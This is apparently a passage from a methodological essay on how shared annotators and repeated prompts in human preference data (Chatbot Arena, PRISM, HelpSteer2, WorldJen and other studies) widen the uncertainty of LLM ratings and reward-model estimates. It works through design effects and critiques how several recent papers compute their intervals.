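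### What correlation does to a near-tie

Lee mainly studies how many labels it takes to tell two policies apart. Detecting a difference at the 5% level with 90% probability takes about 2.63/δ² labels, where δ is the distance of the win rate from 50%. A typical pair in the Arena sample has a win rate 32 points from 50% and needs only 26 labels, while a near-tie with a true win rate of 55% needs 1,051. Near-ties are fairly common, as 6 of the 34 pairs had win rates within 10 points of 50%.

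These numbers assume independent labels. To check how sensitive they are, Lee recalculated them as if all the labels formed one cluster with correlation ρ. The required number is then

n = n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ),

where n₀ is the number needed under independence. The second column of the table gives Lee's results for the near-tie. The other two apply the same reasoning to labels shared equally among 100 or 1,000 annotators, as does the bottom row.

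| Correlation | All labels in one cluster | 100 annotators | 1,000 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,051 | 1,051 | 1,051 |
| 0.0001 | 1,174 | 1,052 | 1,051 |
| 0.001 | unattainable | 1,061 | 1,051 |
| 0.01 | unattainable | 1,163 | 1,052 |
| 0.1 | unattainable | unattainable | 1,057 |

If all the labels belong to one cluster, they are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent labels. At a correlation ρ of 0.001, that limit is 1,000, just short of the 1,051 needed. Lee calls the single-cluster assumption conservative. It amounts to one person supplying every label, so it is far too pessimistic for planning a study with many annotators.

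The last row is more worrying, because the correlation between labels from the same person was about 0.12 in the story-writing study. With that correlation, a study would need at least 127 annotators to detect the near-tie, however many labels each gave. With 1,000 annotators, it would need hardly more labels than if all the labels were independent.

### Repeated prompts before de-duplication

Lee's result concerns labels on one pair of policies at a time. A rating that combines all pairs could still have larger prompt clusters if the same prompt appeared in several pairs. In a later release of about 140,000 Arena conversations, different pairs almost never share a prompt, according to AIMS Lab's online summary, *Arena 140K*.

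However, the released data understate how often people ask the same thing because, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out, Arena removes duplicates before releasing data. Its researchers had submitted models to Arena, so they could examine the raw requests the site sent them. Removing duplicates from 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025 discarded 20% on average and 26.5% in March. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

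The effect of duplicates on the standard error depends on how often each prompt repeats, as well as on the overall share of duplicates. If every repeated prompt appeared exactly twice, a 20% loss from removing duplicates would mean that a label shares its prompt with 1.4 labels on average, counting itself. At a correlation of 0.1 between labels on the same prompt, that increases the standard error by only 2%. If a single greeting instead made up 1% of the conversations, or about 1,970 of them, the average would be about 21 and the standard error would be 1.7 times as large as with independent labels.

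That second calculation applies to an estimate that uses all the rows, such as a weight on length. In a comparison of two policies with 500 labels, the same greeting would account for only five labels and have almost no effect. Lee's finding about win rates would therefore probably still hold with the duplicates included, but extending it to a reward model trained on the raw data would be unwise.

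### How labels are spread over people

One Arena release does allow clustering by annotator. LMSYS (2023), the group that started the site, published 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023 with an anonymised user ID for each. They came from about 13,000 IP addresses, or 2.5 labels per address. The ratio was similar for all the labels from the site's first three months, which Arena (2024) puts at about 53,000 from 19,000 addresses. (An address is only a rough guide to a person, since people share connections and use several.)

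A few annotators gave far more labels than average. *am-ELO* (2025), which tests a rating method on the 2023 release, keeps only annotators with at least 50 labels. These 42 annotators gave 4,321 labels, about 103 each. If each address was one annotator, they made up 0.3% of the annotators and supplied 13% of the labels.

Such a group affects some estimates more than others. The average annotator gave 2.5 labels, but averaged over rows, the annotator behind a row gave at least 15. An estimated weight on length uses all of a person's labels. If those labels had a correlation of 0.02 with each other, as in the constructed study, the weight's standard error would be at least 13% larger than one calculated as if rows were independent.

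Clustering by annotator affects a win rate between two particular policies much less. The release has 20 policies, which make 190 pairs, so even an annotator with 103 labels gives only about one label for every two pairs. If the site matches policies roughly at random, hardly anyone judges the same pair twice. Lee's broader conclusion may be right for Arena's win rates, although the test by prompt doesn't establish it.

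Dropping the occasional annotators, as *am-ELO* does, makes the problem worse. With the same correlation of 0.02, the 4,321 labels from 42 people count as at most about 1,420 independent labels, while the full release could count as up to 25,600. *am-ELO* needs many labels per person because it estimates a separate scale for each annotator. Liu and colleagues instead derived the scale from annotators' recorded characteristics.

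Allowing for these differences improved predictions only slightly, reducing the mean squared error from 0.1234 with a common scale to 0.1208. Annotators may still differ considerably in ways a scale can't represent, such as a preference for long answers or for one policy's style.

The question cannot be pursued with later data, because LMArena's (2025) release of 140,000 conversations, collected between 17 April and 25 July 2025, has no annotator IDs. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) used about 89,000 comparisons from this release in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. They note that one person may have given several labels, and treat each label as if it came from a different user.

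They also found that 72% of the decisive labels cancel one-to-one with an opposite label on the same pair of policies, which they take as a sign of conflicting groups of people. But if one policy in a pair won 64% of the time, 36 labels in every 100 would cancel 36 others, giving the same 72% even if everyone had the same tastes and chose with some noise. Separating disagreement between people from noise in each person's choices requires knowing which labels came from the same person.

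The evidence on language is stronger. Rankings fitted to labels in one language or language family separated the policies much more clearly than rankings fitted to random groups of labels. Some of the groups had as few as 50 labels for 52 policies, so individual rankings are unreliable. Still, the result suggests that people who write in the same language share preferences that a single rating does not capture. Arena records the language, so a developer can at least include it in the model.

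*The Leaderboard Illusion* provides a direct test of Arena's published intervals, in which the same model was submitted to Arena twice under different names. The scores were 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of about 21 points. The 17-point difference is about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference implied by those margins, so it is consistent with the intervals. But a single difference of this size would also be unremarkable if the true standard error were twice as large. The test is also lenient because annotators who like the model's style raise both scores, so their effect tends to cancel out in the difference.

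### Many participants with few labels each

PRISM identifies every participant, and its design is much better suited to generalizing to other people. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a reward model on 26,876 pairs from 1,391 participants, about 19 pairs each.

Suppose the annotators' weights on length vary as much as in the constructed study, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the annotators each supply the same number of labels. The standard error of the average weight is then 0.0146, compared with 0.0122 if the rows were independent. If 40 people had supplied the same total number of labels, the standard error would be 0.049.

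Raj studies how participants use the rating scale. PRISM's participants scored each answer from 0 to 100, and some were more generous than others or used a wider range. Raj therefore fitted a line for each participant, with its own offset and slope, to convert the model's reward into that person's score. Lines based on few ratings are unreliable, so the method pulls each line towards the average, more strongly when the participant gave fewer ratings.

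Among 1,394 participants, this reduced the typical error in predicting held-out scores from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.58%. Raj resampled whole participants 4,000 times and obtained a 95% interval from 7.59% to 9.42%. Resampling participants is appropriate for a claim about other people like those in PRISM. The interval is narrow because there are so many participants, even though the number of ratings each gave ranged from 6 to 144. The interval treats the trained reward model and the policies in the data as fixed, so it does not apply to a new reward model or new policies.

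The result does not imply a high correlation between a person's preference labels. The individual lines removed about 16% of the squared error, but the offsets alone removed about 14%, and an offset cancels in a choice between two responses. The slopes removed only about another 2%.

Raj finds real differences in slope, much larger than noise in the ratings would produce. But a slope changes how strongly someone reacts to the reward, not which response they prefer, so accuracy at predicting choices was 68.3% with and without the correction. On MultiPref, where people compared two responses directly, the correction reduced the error by just 0.47%, which Raj attributes to a statistical model designed for continuous scores.

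None of this measures how much people differ in the value they place on length, accuracy or tone, which is the variation that matters most for a reward weight. Researchers could estimate that variation from PRISM by comparing a reward model's standard errors with and without clustering by participant.

Recorded characteristics are a poor substitute for participant IDs. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained the differences between participants' lines. After correcting for the number of tests, only the relationship between gender and the offset remained, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. This is evidence against assuming that labels become independent once a model includes annotators' demographics, at least where demographics affect labels through how a person uses the scale.

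### What each data set makes possible

The main public data sets differ in whether anyone can calculate a clustered standard error from them.

| Data set | Annotators | Labels per pair | Annotator IDs | Possible clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,391 in Raj's study, about 19 labels each | 1 | yes | annotator, which also covers prompts |
| MultiPref | crowdworkers and screened experts | 4 | yes | annotator and prompt |
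| Arena, 2023 release | about 13,000 addresses, about 2.5 labels each | almost always 1 | yes | annotator and prompt |
| Arena, 2025 release | visitors to the site | almost always 1 | no | prompt |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | a vendor's annotators | 3–5 | no | prompt |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | crowdworkers | 1 | no | prompt |

For the last three, nobody outside the organisation that collected the data can count how many labels each person gave. A few people may have given most of them, but an interval that treats rows as independent would be the same either way.

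*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) shows how processing can also hide disagreement. Nvidia had three to five annotators rate each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). It kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and averaged them. It then dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three ratings were more than two points apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

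Agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Much of that increase follows from the procedure of keeping the three most similar labels. If five annotators chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, so this procedure would produce perfect agreement from random choices. The real scale has six values, so the effect is weaker but in the same direction.

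Such filtering may well make the reward model more accurate, which was its purpose, but it harms uncertainty estimates because it removes the pairs on which people's tastes differ most. An interval computed from the remaining pairs describes preferences where people tend to agree, and the averaged label does not show how much they differed.

Before the last filter, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The developers suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that people favour what they read last. Without annotator IDs, one can't check whether all annotators lean this way or a few who labelled many pairs account for the gap.

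### Removing inconsistent annotators

Annotator IDs also let researchers check whether an annotator is consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many recorded preferences are not genuine, because the same person gives very different answers to the same question. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Random inconsistency of this kind is not a clustering problem. It adds noise to each row, which lowers the correlation between a person's labels, and ordinary standard errors already account for it. Inconsistency matters more if unreliable annotators also lean in one direction, and Ghafouri and colleagues found this in PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. (These are ratings of single prompts, not preference labels.)

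The less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators raised the average rating and changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract describes them as the shift caused by filtering. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, 6.6 points.

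Inconsistency does not explain all of the 18.6%, because removing annotators at random would also change some close majorities. The consistency measure may also depend on how high a person's ratings are. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so harsh raters can look more reliable than they are. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent people would improve a reward model.

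The shift is nevertheless large compared with sampling error. The reported test statistic implies a standard error of about 1.4 points for the average rating, clustered by annotator. Dropping the less consistent half of the annotators would move the average by more than four times that amount. A developer who keeps only the consistent annotators is estimating the average of a different population.

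## How recent studies compute their intervals

Recent papers often print an interval beside each rating, and its meaning depends on what the researchers resampled. *HEART* (2026) compares how well people and language models reply to someone in distress. *WorldJen* rates six video models. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a language model, and visitors to a website chose between the models' answers. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can rebuild a filmed task as a working simulation.

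These examples aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common each method is. The table also includes the story-writing experiment and Raj's study of PRISM for contrast, because both allowed for new annotators.

| Study | Basis of the interval | Annotators | Sharing ignored | Claim the interval can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HEART* | number of comparisons | 15 | annotators, conversations, responses | none at 95%, since it is too narrow even for independent labels |
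| *WorldJen*, people | resampled votes | 7 | annotators, prompts, responses | how these seven people judge these videos |
| *WorldJen*, AI judge | resampled prompts | one AI judge | choice of judge | how this judge would rank the models on similar prompts |
| Huang and colleagues | resampled votes | website visitors | visitors, repeated questions | how similar visitors would vote, if few of them voted often |
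| Tang and colleagues | resampled groups of source videos | 12 | annotators | how these 12 people would judge similar videos |
| Story-writing experiment | model with annotator and pair effects | 7 | none within a matchup | how similar students would judge similar stories |
| Raj | resampled participants | 1,394 | policies and reward model held fixed | how well this reward model predicts similar people's scores |

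### A formula that only counts comparisons

*HEART* ranks 18 sources of replies, including 16 language models, with a Bradley-Terry model. It takes the standard error of a log-strength to be √(1/n), where n is the number of comparisons involving that source. But a comparison with evenly matched rivals adds only 0.25 to the information, not 1. With 18 sources and independent labels, the standard error should be about 1.9/√n. A 95% interval from the published formula would therefore cover the true value only about 70% of the time, before any allowance for shared annotators. (A figure caption in the paper describes a different method, with eight judges and bootstrap intervals.)

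If the paper's 42,000 comparisons were spread evenly, the published formula would give each rating a margin of error of about 5 points, but with independent labels the margin should be about 9. At the top of the ranking, GPT-5 scored 1611.8 and Polaris 4.0 scored 1604.0. The 7.8-point difference is 2.2 standard errors by the published formula but only 1.1 by the corrected one, so the order of the two is uncertain.

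*HEART*'s finding that annotators preferred language models' replies to human ones is also less certain than one would expect from the number of comparisons. Annotators chose the model's reply in 46.8% of these comparisons and the human's in 35.8%, with the rest tied, so models won about 57% of the decided cases. If the 15 annotators did equal amounts of work, this lead would stop being significant once the models' win rate had a standard deviation across annotators above about 12 percentage points. In the story-writing experiment, the standard deviation was about 16.5 points. *HEART*'s annotators agreed with each other 79.5% of the time, so theirs may well be smaller. But the human replies came from only 12 writers, and a claim about people in general should also account for how the result might vary with other writers.

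The 95% interval for GPT-5's 227-point lead over Llama 3.1 70B would exclude zero even if annotators' preferences between the two models varied as much as they did between GPT-5 and GPT-4o in the story-writing experiment. In that case, the interval would extend about 70 points either side of the estimate.

### Seven people and three tiers

In *WorldJen*, the intervals for human ratings extend about 20 points on either side of the estimate, and those for the AI judge extend about 65. The two sets of intervals come from different methods, so the narrower ones for human ratings don't mean that people were more precise judges.

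The AI judge scored all six models' videos for each of 50 prompts. The scores rank the models on each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into 15 pairs, giving 750 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, each interval would extend about 36 points. Resampling whole prompts keeps each ranking together, which multiplies this by √(7/3) = 1.53, the factor for rankings of six, to give about 55 points. More lopsided results explain some of the remaining difference. For the human ratings, the researchers resampled 2,696 votes individually, which treats them all as independent.

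They divide the models into three tiers and call the boundary below the top tier unambiguous because the 54-point gap there exceeds the 20-point margin. They treat the three middle-tier models as tied, although these span 56 points. If the votes are independent, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 15 points, so both gaps would be significant.

Allowing for differences between annotators puts both in doubt. Three of the seven annotators cast 750 votes each and the other four cast 446 in total, so the effective number of annotators is about 4.2. If their preferences between two models varied as much as in the story-writing example above, the standard error of a difference would be about 61 points and the design effect about 17. The 259-point gap between the best and worst models would still be significant, but the 107-point gap above the bottom tier would not. If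 the variance were a tenth as large, the standard error would be 24 points. The 107-point gap would then be significant, but the 54-point gap still would not be, because of the t multiplier for seven annotators.

Tastes in video may vary less than tastes in fiction. One annotator judged all 750 pairs twice and gave the same answer 89.7% of the time, whereas different annotators agreed on only 66.9% of pairs. If the others are as consistent, most of the disagreement comes from differences in taste rather than carelessness. These could be reactions to particular videos, which tend to average out over many pairs, or lasting preferences for one model's style, which do not. The released votes include annotator IDs, so anyone could check by fitting separate ratings for each annotator.

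### Votes from a website

Huang and colleagues collected votes in two stages. AI agents trained their models, and visitors compared the models' answers. The agents then used those votes for further training before a second round of comparisons. Both rounds included NVIDIA Instruct, NVIDIA's version of the same model. Huang and colleagues computed the ratings from 795 votes in the first stage and 1,096 in the second, and the intervals from 1,000 resamples of votes.

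The Bradley-Terry fit also estimates weights for how much people reward length and formatting. It includes a rating for each model, so the weight on length doesn't absorb a model's general quality. These weights are among the reward estimates most affected by differences in taste between annotators.

A reader can calculate how large a design effect would make a result lose significance at the 5% level, even without knowing how many votes each person cast. This break-even value is the square of estimate/(1.96 × standard error). The table gives it for four results, using standard errors calculated from the published intervals and resampling shares.

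| Result | Estimate divided by standard error | Break-even design effect |
|---|---|---|
| People reward longer answers (second stage) | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| People reward lists (first stage) | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| NVIDIA Instruct beats the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with no adjustment for style (second stage) | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| People reward bold text (first stage) | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The effect of length in the second stage would survive substantial clustering, but the effect of bold text would not survive much, and its estimated weight in the second stage was close to zero. NVIDIA Instruct's lead held in 99.5% of resamples, but its break-even design effect is only 1.7. If one person's votes had a correlation of 0.12, as in the story-writing experiment, clustering would reach that level when the average vote came from someone who had cast about seven relevant votes. Most visitors to a public website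 probably cast fewer, but a few enthusiasts could raise the average. Huang and colleagues discarded all votes from browsers that mostly failed their checks, so they can group votes by browser and could also resample whole browsers.

Some comparisons between the stages are doubtful even if every vote is independent. The weight on length rose from 0.17 to 0.39, an increase of only about 1.7 standard errors, yet Huang and colleagues describe length as counting for more in the later votes.

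They also report that eight of the ten agents narrowed their model's gap to NVIDIA Instruct, with a median gain of 28 points. All ten comparisons use the same two ratings of NVIDIA Instruct, so sampling error in those ratings moves every gap in the same direction. That error alone has a standard error of about 35 points if NVIDIA Instruct received an average share of the votes. Eight gains out of ten are therefore much weaker evidence than eight successes in ten independent trials. Resampling the votes from both stages and recalculating the median gain each time would account for the shared error. The largest gain, 172 points for the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, is over three times its standard error of about 50 and much harder to explain by chance.

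Resampling votes also treats the choice of comparisons as fixed. But the website increasingly matched models with close ratings, so earlier votes affected which pairs people saw later.

### Resampling the source material

Tang and colleagues accounted for shared material more carefully. They report that they computed their 95% intervals by resampling groups of source videos, so that related clips stay together, as do versions of the same task for different robots.

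For the human ratings, 12 annotators gave 243 usable judgments, three on each of 81 comparisons. Resampling videos holds these 12 people fixed. This probably matters less than it does in *WorldJen*, because each annotator gave only about 20 judgments, spread over ten systems, so a system's rating depends on about four judgments from each person. If judgments by the same annotator had a correlation of 0.12, allowing for annotators would widen a system's interval by about 17%.

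The choice of annotators is a bigger limitation. All 12 were co-authors of the paper or company employees, so we can't use an interval calculated from their votes to determine whether outsiders would agree. Tang and colleagues report the highest point estimate for a reference system that people had helped to build, and they cite people's preference for it as support for treating it as a high-quality reference. That support is limited because the system's position is based on 13 comparisons with the AI agents, with only 39 judgments.

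### What Miller's advice covers

Miller recommended in 2024 clustering standard errors when test questions come in related groups. The largest ratio of clustered to ordinary standard errors he measured was 3.05, on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. If the groups were equal in size, that ratio would imply a correlation of about 0.54 between questions on the same passage. RACE-H has a ratio of 1.10 and between three and four questions per passage, so the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.1.

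This is good advice for shared prompts, but it doesn't cover shared annotators. Miller considers tests that score each answer, and his formula allows for one kind of group. Applied to *WorldJen*, it would cluster the votes by prompt and hold the seven annotators fixed. With 50 prompts and an effective 4.2 annotators, the variance in preferences between prompts would have to be about 12 times the variance between annotators for the two to contribute equally to the error. Clustering by prompt alone could therefore account for only the smaller part of the error.

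Miller also suggests reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions. For human ratings, the equivalent is the number of annotators and the share of labels from each. *WorldJen* reports both, which made the calculations above possible. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for ordinary averages but makes an exception for complicated sampling schemes and estimators. A rating fitted to votes that share both annotators and prompts seems to fall under that exception.

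### When the simple interval is enough

Researchers sometimes have to treat rows as independent, as with Arena's 2025 release, which has no annotator IDs. The simple interval may also be nearly right if most people voted only a few times. If researchers reported a break-even design effect with it, readers could at least see how much clustering it would take to change the conclusion.

*WorldJen* had only seven annotators, and three of them did most of the work. A clustered standard error would be unreliable with so few, and a t multiplier would only partly correct it. This is a reasonable argument for the simple interval, but researchers who choose it for this reason should limit their claims to the people who voted.

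The simple interval can even be too wide if it only needs to cover how a fixed panel, such as *WorldJen*'s seven annotators, would vote on the same pairs again. The annotator who judged every pair twice changed 10.3% of the answers. If the others are equally consistent, repeating a vote adds a variance of about 0.05, compared with the 0.25 that the simple method assumes for an evenly matched pair. The published intervals would then be about twice as wide as necessary.
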